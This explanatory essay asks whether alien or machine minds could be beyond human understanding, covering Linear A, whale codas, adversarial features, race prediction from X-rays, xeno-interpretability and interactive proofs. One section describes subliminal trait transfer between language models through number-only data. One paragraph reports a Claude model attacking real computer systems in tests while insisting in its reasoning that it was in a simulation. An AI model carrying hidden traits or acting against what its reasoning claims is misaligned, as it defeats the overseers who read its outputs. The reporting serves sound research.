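Linear A is older and its surviving texts are much shorter. They contain about 7,400 signs in total, enough to fill roughly three printed pages, and most are lists. Many of the signs resemble those of Linear B, so scholars can reasonably guess how the words sounded. They can also read the numbers. The word ku-ro probably means "total", because the number beside it is often the sum of those above it. But scholars have found no language clearly related to the one in the texts.

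Names helped Ventris work out the sounds of the script, and from the sounds he recognised a language that people already knew. Scholars also seem to recognise a few place names in Linear A, including the town of Phaistos, but there the sounds spell words that nobody knows.

### How much text is enough

The mathematician Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how much coded text someone needs before only one solution is likely to make sense. He called this amount the unicity distance:

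U = H/D

H is the number of bits needed to specify the key. D is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits by which its patterns make each character more predictable than a random one.

Some newspaper puzzles replace each letter of an English message with another letter. Such a puzzle has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so H is about 88 bits. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter in ordinary text carries only about 1.5. D is therefore about 3.2, and U is 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. Several keys may produce sensible English if the puzzle is much shorter than that, but probably only the right key will if it is much longer.

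A script with 90 syllable signs has a larger key, about 459 bits. If each sign were only two bits more predictable than a random one, about 230 signs would be enough to determine the key. The surviving Linear A texts contain more than thirty times as many. If they recorded a language scholars knew well, there would in theory be enough text to decipher them.

But the redundancy helps only a reader who can tell sense from nonsense. A person who knew no English could solve the newspaper puzzle correctly and have no way of knowing it. For Linear A, the missing key is more a dictionary than a list of sounds. A dictionary is far longer, and many of the words appear only once or twice. Much more text would help, especially stories or letters. So would a single tablet with the same text in Linear A and a known language.

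Nobody can calculate a unicity distance for sperm whales, because that would require knowing how many ways codas could be translated and what a whale is likely to say.

Humans wrote both scripts, so an alien way of thinking can't explain why Linear A remains unread. For the same reason, the success with Linear B is weak evidence that people could read an alien script. Ventris assumed that clerks on Crete would mention nearby towns, and scholars of Linear A assume that clerks add up their lists. Both assumptions are sensible for people who keep accounts, but they may not hold for another species.

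### A message from Mars orbit

On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars broadcast a simulated alien message to Earth, according to Xataka On's *A Father and Daughter Decoded an 'Alien' Signal From Mars*. The artist Daniela de Paulis had designed the message with a small group for a project called "A Sign in Space". Live Science's *Father-daughter team decodes 'alien signal' from Mars* reports that the group included astronomers, a computer scientist and a poet. Three observatories picked up the signal, and anyone could try to decode it.

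About 5,000 people gathered online and extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). Ken Chaffin, an American, and his daughter Keli decoded it and sent de Paulis the solution on 7 June 2024, 380 days after the broadcast.

Ken Chaffin had treated the data as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly change value according to simple rules. The online magazine Galaxus reports that the Chaffins ran simulations for thousands of hours before five clusters of dots appeared. They recognised these as amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The message is in motion, and this arrangement lasts only about a tenth of a second, according to the television station KVIA.

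For most of that year, the volunteers had all the data but hadn't found the right way to process it. They were in a similar position to the explorers with the keyed box, except that the volunteers' search was short enough to finish.

The Chaffins also had to recognise the answer when it appeared. According to the SETI Institute, the solution de Paulis received described the picture as using "universal organic molecular diagram notation". Amino acids may be the same everywhere, but the way chemists draw them is a human convention. If the picture had shown something no human had ever drawn, the Chaffins might have missed it and kept searching.

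The designers confirmed that they had intended the picture to show amino acids, but left people to decide what it meant. The community had not agreed on an answer when KVIA reported on the solution. The senders might have been describing their own bodies, asking whether we have the same chemistry, or telling us what they eat. With a real message, we might wait years for a reply before ruling out even one of these. Here, the designers could have answered the question in a sentence, so the disagreement shows only that a picture alone can leave the sender's purpose unclear.

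### What was missing in each case

| Source | What people can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear B | Read most of it | Nothing essential |
| Linear A | Sound out many words and check some totals | More text, and a known related language |
| Humpback song | Divide it into pieces and describe their patterns | Evidence that the pieces mean anything |
| Sperm whale codas | Identify clans and detect ships | More recordings with context, and tests with playback |
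| "A Sign in Space" | Recognise the picture | The senders' purpose |

Linear A is the clearest case of too little data, made worse by the lack of a related language. Sperm whale researchers are short of both data and shared context. In "A Sign in Space", people had enough data to find the picture but not enough context to interpret it.

None of these cases shows a limit of human comprehension. Showing one would require a source that very probably carried messages, and learners who made no progress even though they had plenty of recordings, knew the circumstances and could test their guesses. Sperm whales might eventually provide such a case. In fifty years, people might have recorded millions of codas, noted what the whales were doing each time, and carried out careful playback experiments. If they could then predict every dive but still couldn't tell what the whales were communicating to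 one another, the commenter's argument would be much stronger.

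## What neural networks find in data that people do not see

The commenter who brought up whale song also doubted that people could understand a huge body of data the way a learning algorithm does. Their example was Deep Dream, a program that fills ordinary pictures with eyes and animals, especially dogs.

Deep Dream's strange pictures are weak evidence for the commenter's claim. Viewers can see the dogs in them, and can learn that there are so many because the network's training photographs included over a hundred breeds. Stronger evidence would be a pattern that networks use successfully and people can't see at all, and researchers have found several candidates.

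### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

A change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes alter real information that networks use and people don't. Many researchers had regarded this sensitivity as a fault in the networks.

They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, including dogs, cats and ships.

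1. They gave each photograph a new label. A photograph of a dog might get the label "cat".
2. They changed its pixels very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
3. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

In one version, the new labels were random. The new network got 63.3% of the test right, whereas anyone who learned from what they could see in these photographs would have to guess, and would get about 10%.

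In a stricter version, every photograph in a category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both tests on photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training photographs | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet selection |
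|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The stricter version is better evidence because visible features would only have misled the network there. In the version with random labels, another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that visible features could account for a small part of the network's success.

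Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are only two categories, with a label y of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if, on average,

E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the worst possible change, δ, from a permitted set of small changes:

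E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The networks had learned features that were useful but not robust. To see how this can happen, suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each one varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. On average, each pixel is 0.05 brighter than normal in photographs of dogs and 0.05 darker in photographs of cats. A single pixel would identify the animal only 52% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it would be wrong about once in 3.5 million photographs. If someone darkened every pixel of a dog's photograph by 0.1, the average would indicate a cat as strongly as it had indicated a dog.

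Nobody could find this pattern by looking, yet it takes only a few sentences to explain. The features in real photographs are presumably much more complicated. Ilyas and colleagues call them "incomprehensible to humans", but their experiment shows only that people don't notice them.

The features seem to belong to the photographs and not just to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original network.

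Later researchers have questioned how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are linked to patterns that people recognise. A network might rely on a small but informative detail, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which a slight change can disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn a good representation of images from them alone.

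*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered images exploit a weakness in one particular network rather than a feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility. Such images don't explain their result, because the new network could do well on ordinary photographs only by learning something true of them.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could predict from a chest X-ray whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally assume this is almost impossible. The researchers treat race as a social category more than a biological one, so it isn't obvious what an X-ray could show about it.

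They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients, in three collections. Their networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the measure used for the retinal networks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on one collection scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the others.

The networks might have been relying on ordinary clues, such as patients' weight or diseases that are more common in one group. The researchers then checked this by trying to predict race from these clues alone.

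| Information used to predict race | Score |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index, which relates weight to height | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

They also tried to find where in the image the information was. Clipping the brightest areas, to remove information about bone density, made little difference. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When they filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays.

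In one check, the team trained a network on images chosen so that diseases were equally common in each group, and the network scored only 0.75. The networks may therefore have relied on disease more than the other checks suggest, or the selection may have left too few images to learn from.

Other researchers think the networks use less mysterious clues. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar study of heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

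Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used AI to put such clues into words. Their program compares small samples from two sets of X-rays and proposes differences. It then ranks the proposals by how much better they fit one full set than the other. When the researchers used it to compare X-rays by race, they concluded that networks rely on differences in how hospitals take the images rather than on anatomy.

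This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that networks still succeeded when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital. RadDiff is also unreliable. Its first choice scored 47% on 57 tests with known answers, counting partial matches as half, and 23% on the hardest of them. It can propose only differences that someone could put into words, so it would give a familiar description even if the networks were using something else. The explanation still seems to be disputed four years after the discovery.

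### A liking for wolves in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests how well it works.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

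Nief and colleagues did most of their work with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They trained students on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, using a cheap method called LoRA. This leaves the model's own numbers, or weights, unchanged and learns a correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the table of original weights, B and A are two much narrower tables, and α controls the size of the correction. The rank, r, is the width of the narrow tables and limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training would adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

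The trait passed to the student only under certain conditions. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher that was supposed to love wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full training, the effect disappeared. Preferences for wolves, eagles and owls passed best at around rank 64, and the preference for cats at rank 8. The preference for dolphins did not pass at all.

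The effect also depended on the opening instruction, which normally tells the model that it is Qwen. When the researchers trained the student with this instruction but told it during the test that it was ChatGPT, at most 19.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. When they switched off the correction at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, they saw very little effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is a fragile side effect of the training method. This may not be true in every case, since Cloud and colleagues found the phenomenon reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method.

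Someone could read all 10,000 answers and never guess that they had anything to do with wolves. But she would be missing the model that produced the numbers, much as the explorers with the alien box were missing the key. Researchers with access to the models have found part of the explanation. Schrodi and colleagues identified the digits on which the teacher and the student would make different predictions. When they hid those digits during training, the trait no longer passed to the student. It is less clear why a preference for wolves would make some digits more likely than others. Zur and colleagues suspect that the model links unrelated words and numbers, so that making one more likely also makes others more likely.

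### Representations that fit no human concept

In these three cases, people know what the network has detected: the category of a photograph, a patient's race, or a liking for an animal. A network might also detect something people have no concept for.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a xeno-representation as a stable structure inside a network that affects what the network does and tracks a distinction that no human concept adequately captures. Claiming that such structures exist is stronger than claiming that a machine might have ideas nobody has thought of, since people can often follow a new idea once someone has stated it.

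The paper depends on the distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, measure when it is active, and change the network's behaviour by altering it. They have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. Sometimes they can do both. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern inside language models that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

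Pierucci and colleagues argue that identification could succeed where interpretation fails. Research on smell illustrates how this might work. Researchers have used a neural network to build a map that places molecules with similar smells close together. Other researchers can use the map to predict how animals' smell receptors and brains will respond, even though people have few words for smells and none for most positions on the map.

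The argument that xeno-representations could exist is based on counting. The state of a network layer at any moment is a list of numbers. Each property of the state corresponds to the set of possible states that have it, and every set of states defines a possible property. If the numbers vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and the sets of states outnumber all finite descriptions, just as the real numbers do, so some properties have no finite description.

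Real networks store numbers to a limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A network with N states has 2ᴺ possible properties, and someone could describe any of them by listing a yes or no for each state. A layer of 20 units that could each be only on or off would have about a million states, and the list would take up as much computer memory as a short novel. With 100 units, the list would have about 10³⁰ answers, more than all the world's computers could store. Most of these properties have no description much shorter than the full list.

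The mathematics is sound, but very little about networks follows from it. A panel of 100 light switches has exactly as many possible properties, and no one thinks it has concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave it to experiments to determine whether trained networks use any properties that people can't interpret.

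Another reason the infinite version can't help them is that a real network can only use properties that have a finite description. If a network uses a property, some finite calculation must detect it, and the weights that carry out the calculation are a finite description of the property. The open question is whether people could turn a description made of billions of weights into one short enough to understand. We can't answer that by counting, because a few properties out of a vast number can have short descriptions, and training may favour those.

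Their argument about existing research is more persuasive. Researchers who look inside language models usually begin with a human concept and search for a pattern that matches it, so it is unsurprising that they keep finding familiar concepts, such as truth, refusal and sentiment. Even when a method finds patterns without this guidance, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label the results. The familiar concepts found so far are therefore weak evidence that there is little else to find.

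### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network and considering meaning last. They would look for a structure with three characteristics.

- Researchers can find it again reliably in a defined range of situations.
- Changing it has consistent effects on what the network does.
- Attempts to say what it represents give weak or conflicting answers, even though the structure itself is stable.

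To test the second of these, researchers would alter the structure and compare the results with those of doing nothing. If Z is the structure's value and Y is some measurable feature of the output, they would check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means setting the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Researchers would also need to make equally large changes in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will affect the output. If they had searched through many structures to find a promising one, they would have to test it again on new data, because a long search will turn up striking coincidences.

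The feature Y needn't mean anything. For example, it might be whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Even a strong effect wouldn't prove that the structure was alien, since someone might later find an ordinary interpretation.

The paper's examples are all hypothetical. In one, a single structure in a neural network responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. Each overturns an expectation. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the network might be following a more exact rule, which "overturned expectation" describes roughly.

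If researchers did find such a structure, they would probably name it, collect cases, and work out when it applied and what it led to, as scientists usually do with an unfamiliar regularity. After enough practice, they might acquire a new concept, much as people acquired the concept of entropy. The third characteristic on the list shows that present concepts don't fit, but it can't show that no future concept will. Pierucci and colleagues hope that some xeno-representations will eventually become understandable.

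### Putting a network's states into words

Other researchers are trying to translate networks' internal states directly, and Pierucci and colleagues describe two methods for doing this. A Natural Language Autoencoder describes a network's internal state in ordinary language, then tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

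This gives researchers a way to measure how much of a network's activity is preserved when it is put into words, but the score is hard to interpret. Suppose the rebuilt states captured 70% of the variation in the originals. The missing 30% might be noise, information that a better description would have included, or information that no description could express. The 70% could also overstate how much a human reader can learn from the descriptions. Just as a list of numbers can carry a liking for wolves, a description's choice of words could carry information that the rebuilding program can use and a human reader can't. To test for this, researchers could reword each description without changing its meaning, then check whether the program can still rebuild the state.

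The second method, the Jacobian Lens, identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the network's answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, a term from psychology for the part of the mind whose contents are available for speech and planning. Patterns in J-space are the best placed to affect what the network says, but they make up only part of its activity. Xeno-representations would be easiest to overlook in the rest, though much of it may be routine processing, no stranger than the workings of a person's visual system, which people can't report on either.

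Neither method accepts a network's account of what it is doing without checking it, and such accounts can be unreliable. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Anyone who studies these models has to decide which of their statements to trust, and could choose wrongly, as aAlice did with human statements.

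### Whether different networks learn the same things

Huh and colleagues propose, in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different tasks or different kinds of data, such as text and images. If every successful learner ended up with much the same picture of the world, people might expect to share it. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people see are shadows of a single deeper reality.

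Gröger, Wen and Brbić found a weaker pattern. When they adjusted the similarity measures for model size, much of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but different models still tended to place the same things close together. Similarly, two maps of Europe might both show Brussels near Antwerp and Lisbon near Setúbal, but show different distances between Belgium and Portugal. They call their version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

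If either hypothesis is true, research on one network should help to explain others. But people still might not understand any of them, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, because two networks might converge on a distinction that no human concept expresses. A modest example is the experiment with mislabelled photographs, in which networks of different designs picked up similar features and people saw none of them. A third proposal, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, is more encouraging because it predicts that the features networks share are especially likely to match patterns of activity in human brains.

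The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that advanced AI systems' concepts of ordinary things such as dogs and tables probably won't become more alien as the systems improve, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. According to the essay, their theoretical concepts will probably diverge much more from ours, because people themselves keep replacing theirs. The ancient Greeks had much the same idea of a dog as we do, but a very different idea of matter.

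The first suggestion is doubtful, since networks already recognise dogs partly by features that people don't use. The second is plausible, but people may still be able to learn a new theoretical concept. In the essay's thought experiment, a modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronic devices and struggles to explain how they work. She would fail if she had only an afternoon, but she might succeed with a class of bright children and fifteen years, because people then had the same kind of brain as modern physics students.

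### Not yet explained, or not explainable

Nobody has fully explained how networks read race from X-rays, or put most non-robust features into words. These gaps would support the weak unlearnability hypothesis only if they showed that people couldn't succeed in reasonable time, and people have been working on these problems for less than a decade. Ophthalmologists eventually learned to see what the retinal networks had found, which is a reason not to conclude too much from these gaps.

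A long failure to understand a neural network would be stronger evidence of a limit on human comprehension than a long failure to understand a whale, because researchers have far better access to the network. They can read every number inside a network they control, give it the same input a thousand times, change one part and leave the rest alone, or train a second copy with different data. If well-equipped teams did all this for several decades and still could not make sense of a structure that clearly governed a network's behaviour, lack of access would no longer be a good explanation for their failure.

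However, we would learn little about aliens even from a complete success, because most of these networks learned from people. Language models learn mainly from what humans have written, and companies then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Image networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, sorted into categories that people named. We should therefore expect to find many human concepts inside them. AlphaZero is a partial exception because it taught itself to play chess, although humans invented the game.

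The overlap can shrink when human approval stops guiding the training. Lee, Cho and Kiela took programs that had learned to communicate in a human language and trained them further, rewarding them only for success at a shared task. The programs still communicated usefully with each other, but their messages drifted away from ordinary language. In a study by Kottur and colleagues, programs achieved almost perfect results with codes they had developed themselves, which people found hard to interpret. An alien species would have developed its language and concepts without any human influence.

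## How a claim about an unknown mind can be checked

Armstrong noted that even if we had an alien civilisation to study, we could be unsure whether we understood the aliens or only thought we did. aAlice has this problem without knowing it, because accurate predictions can seem to confirm a theory that is wrong about what humans want.

### Tests that readers proposed for aAlice

Several readers suggested ways for a learner to catch such a mistake. One would pay little attention to what aliens said about their preferences and try to trade with them instead. If trade were impossible, the reader would study how the aliens used energy, because energy is always scarce and their choices about it should reveal what they value.

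Someone in the thread objected that the same method gives absurd results for humans. A very intelligent alien would see profitable deals that we fail to make, and might conclude that we don't want to be rich. The reader answered that people may not have noticed the deals. Similarly, ants like sugar but don't head for a spill miles away, because they haven't noticed it.

That answer requires the observer to know what each creature has noticed. Someone might have seen a deal years ago, taken a better one and forgotten about it, or lacked the knowledge to profit from it. Armstrong responded that "the assumptions pile up", since the observer has to distinguish people who don't know about an opportunity from those who don't care and those who can't carry out a long plan. He agreed that a learner would have to do all this, but that didn't make it feasible.

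Another reader proposed finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements about it are more accurate. Suppose Alice has filmed several people breaking expensive vases. If they deny it in front of the family and later admit it to a friend, then their private statements are more truthful, at least on this subject. A similar suggestion was that Alice compare people's statements with reality instead of with one another.

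The vase test is good because Alice doesn't have to trust anybody to use it. But she has to know which facts people would rather hide, and for that she already needs some idea of what they want. She also has to assume that people who are honest in private about vases are honest in private about their wishes, since she can't film a wish the way she can film a vase breaking.

### Predicting new cases and changing one thing at a time

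Predictions are the easiest claims to check. The learner writes down what she expects before it happens, then counts how often she is right. She learns most from cases where rival theories disagree. For example, Alice might think people sincerely admire the powerful man they praise in public. A rival theory is that they are afraid of him. Both theories predict more public praise, but they predict different votes in a secret ballot on whether to remove him.

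Suppose Alice predicts that people will vote to keep a man, and they vote him out. This doesn't necessarily show her that they dislike him. Marking a ballot is private and calm, so she can decide that ballots are a ritual, like the mockery behind his back. With that repair she will predict later secret ballots correctly, so the test counts against her theory only once. If she has to add a new rule for every new kind of case, she should begin to doubt the theory, but even a true theory of humans would have many rules and exceptions.

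She could also intervene by making half of the ballots public, chosen at random. If the man wins only those, she can be confident that being watched changes how people vote. This is stronger evidence than she would get from observing elections that differ in many ways at once. It still doesn't show which votes are sincere, because the result is consistent with people telling the truth only in public or only in private.

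Interventions can also change the behavior they are meant to reveal. *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers played friendly calls to marmosets every day, and whole groups of the monkeys became friendlier for a while. A researcher who arrived during that time would have got a false impression of how marmosets normally behave. Other experiments harmed the animals. Sperm whales that heard killer whale calls abandoned feeding or resting dives, and song sparrows exposed to predator sounds raised 40% fewer young.

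### Success at a shared goal

A learner who wants to get something done, and not just describe the other mind, can also check her understanding by seeing whether cooperation works. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan worked out when this is possible for two parties with no common language.

Their theory has a user, who wants something, a server, which might help, and a referee, which stands for whatever determines whether the user has succeeded. For example, if someone wants to print a picture on a printer that accepts an unknown format, she is the user, the printer is the server, and the referee compares the printed page with the picture. A server counts as helpful if some way of dealing with it achieves the goal, even if this user doesn't know that way.

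The user also needs a way to tell, from what she can observe, whether she is making progress. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan call this sensing. Sensing is safe if it eventually gives her a bad signal whenever she is failing. It is viable if some approach keeps getting her a good signal. With safe and viable sensing, she can succeed with any helpful server.

1. Make a list of every possible way of communicating with the server.
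2. Use the first one until the signal is bad.
3. Move on to the next, and continue in the same way.

She uses each approach until she has evidence against it, and after a finite number of failures she reaches one that works, without ever having to be certain that it is the right one.

She may fail many times before she finds an approach that works. If the printer accepts one of 1,024 formats and each takes a minute to try, she can try them all in about 17 hours. If the server responds only to people who begin with a secret 128-bit password, she is no better off than the explorers with the keyed box. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for one natural class of servers, no general method can do much better than working through the list. She can improve her chances by trying the likeliest approaches first. They also conjecture that for some natural classes, the effort required grows only with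 the logarithm of the right approach's position in the list. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so this could make a hopeless search easy.

These results count against the strong hypothesis when the goal is practical and the learner can tell whether she is achieving it. They leave the weak hypothesis open, because the search might take too long. They also concern only whether the learner succeeds, not whether she knows what the server thinks. Goldreich and colleagues equate the meaning of communication with what it achieves, following philosophers such as Wittgenstein. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings one. On this view, the builder has understood enough if he always gets the right slab.

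aAlice's difficulty is that her goal is to help humans, and she can't sense whether she is succeeding. She relies on their public, emotional reactions. When those reactions are insincere, she may get a good signal while she is failing, so her sensing is not safe. If she and the humans were building a bridge together, she could check their progress by walking across it. In Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, the general thesis is that strangers without a common language can communicate meaningfully if their goals are "verifiable and compatible". The bridge meets the first condition, but helping humans get what they really want may not.

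The theory also counts a user as successful if she fails only a finite number of times. This is reasonable when each failure only spoils a page, but not for Shah's imagined alien, for whom a single utterance of the wrong word makes the universe as bad as it can be.

### Testing a translator without a conversation

Whale researchers would like to check a translation without playing anything to the whales. A fluent translation proves little, because a computer program could invent one. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai propose translating each animal's turn separately, shuffling the translations, and checking whether they make more sense in their original order. A program that invents translations can't easily produce a sensible conversation this way, because it never sees the other turns.

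Suppose a program translates three successive whale calls like this:

- Where is the calf?
- She is over by the boat.
- Then call her back.

Three lines can appear in 3! = 6 orders, the original and five others. A judge compares the original with each of the others and says which is more natural. For a conversation of k turns, the score is

score = (shuffled orders that the judge finds less natural than the original) ÷ (k! − 1)

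The order "She is over by the boat. Then call her back. Where is the calf?" is worse than the original, but a judge might not be sure. If the judge prefers the original to four of the five other orders, the score is 0.8. A program that invented each line independently would score 0.5 on average.

One conversation could score well by luck, so researchers need many. Suppose they compare each of 100 conversations with a single random shuffle. A program that chose at random would get about 50 right, and it would get 65 or more right in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests.

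Paradise and colleagues tested the method on languages for which they could check the answers. Fifteen language models translated Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online, including Tulu, Santali and Yakut. One of them, GPT-5, also judged the shuffles. The researchers compared the results with ordinary scores based on the English versions of the articles. When they averaged the scores for each translator, the two measures had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, but for individual articles the correlation was only 0.54. The method is therefore better at ranking translators than at judging a particular translation.

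In another test, GPT-5 invented ten languages that were very unlike human ones. The correlation between translators' scores was 0.78. But the translators had definitions of these languages, which nobody has for whale codas. GPT-5 also wrote the texts, so their content would probably make sense to a human reader.

A correct translation would fail the test if it made equally good sense in any order. Paradise and colleagues imagine this happening with cows that say little except "I'm here. Where are you?" A bad translation could also pass. If each turn began with a higher number than the last, a program could score perfectly by translating only the numbers.

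A consistent misinterpretation could also pass the shuffle test. If the whales were looking for a lost toy and the program wrote "calf" every time, the three lines would still belong in the same order. The test measures coherence, so it can expose a translator that makes things up, but it can't rule out a coherent theory such as aAlice's theory of humans.

The judge also needs some idea of what the speakers might sensibly say. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* gives the example of a language model that assigns a higher probability to "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" than to the same sentence about a giant squid. If the researchers first tell the model that a sperm whale is speaking, the squid sentence becomes the more probable one. They can make this correction because people know what sperm whales eat, but they might not know which correction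 to make for an alien.

Paradise and colleagues also compared the value of recordings and experiments mathematically. They assumed that each experiment provides at most one bit of information about the right translator, and that a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment. Under these assumptions, a learner who uses only recordings could spend a quarter as much as one who uses experiments and find a translator whose error is at most about 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result assumes that she can measure the error, which is much the same as having good sensing, and it ignores how long she takes to search through the translators. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that experiments may be especially useful for reducing the search and for finding out what animals would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

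### Checking a claim without understanding it

A person can sometimes check a claim by someone much more capable without following the reasoning behind it. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover she has no reason to trust.

A well-known example involves a colour-blind man and two balls that look identical to him. His wife says they are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out. She then has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, he can be almost certain that she sees a difference, though he still can't see it.

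Her honesty doesn't matter. He knows the right answer to each question because he tossed the coin, and she can't fake a good record. But he has only checked that the balls differ in some way, and the difference might be a scratch on one of them.

Theorists later proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this kind of questioning to verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an impractically long time. These problems include working out who can force a win in many complicated games. *Universal semantic communication I* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) extended this result to strangers who share no language. The checker tries one interpretation of the stranger's messages after another, and accepts an answer only if the proof works under that interpretation. A wrong interpretation may waste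 time, but it is very unlikely to make the checker accept a false answer. The paper also showed that the method works only for problems in PSPACE.

An alien could use such a proof to convince us that it was far better at mathematics than we are. Proving to us what it wants seems much harder. The colour-blind man can check his wife's answers against a coin toss he saw, but we have no independent record of the alien's wishes.

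### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Mathematicians can also have a computer check a written proof. They translate the proof into a formal language, such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules, so nobody has to understand why the theorem is true to check the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI's much smaller release in August 2026 contained ten proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that all of them were complete in Lean.

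OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

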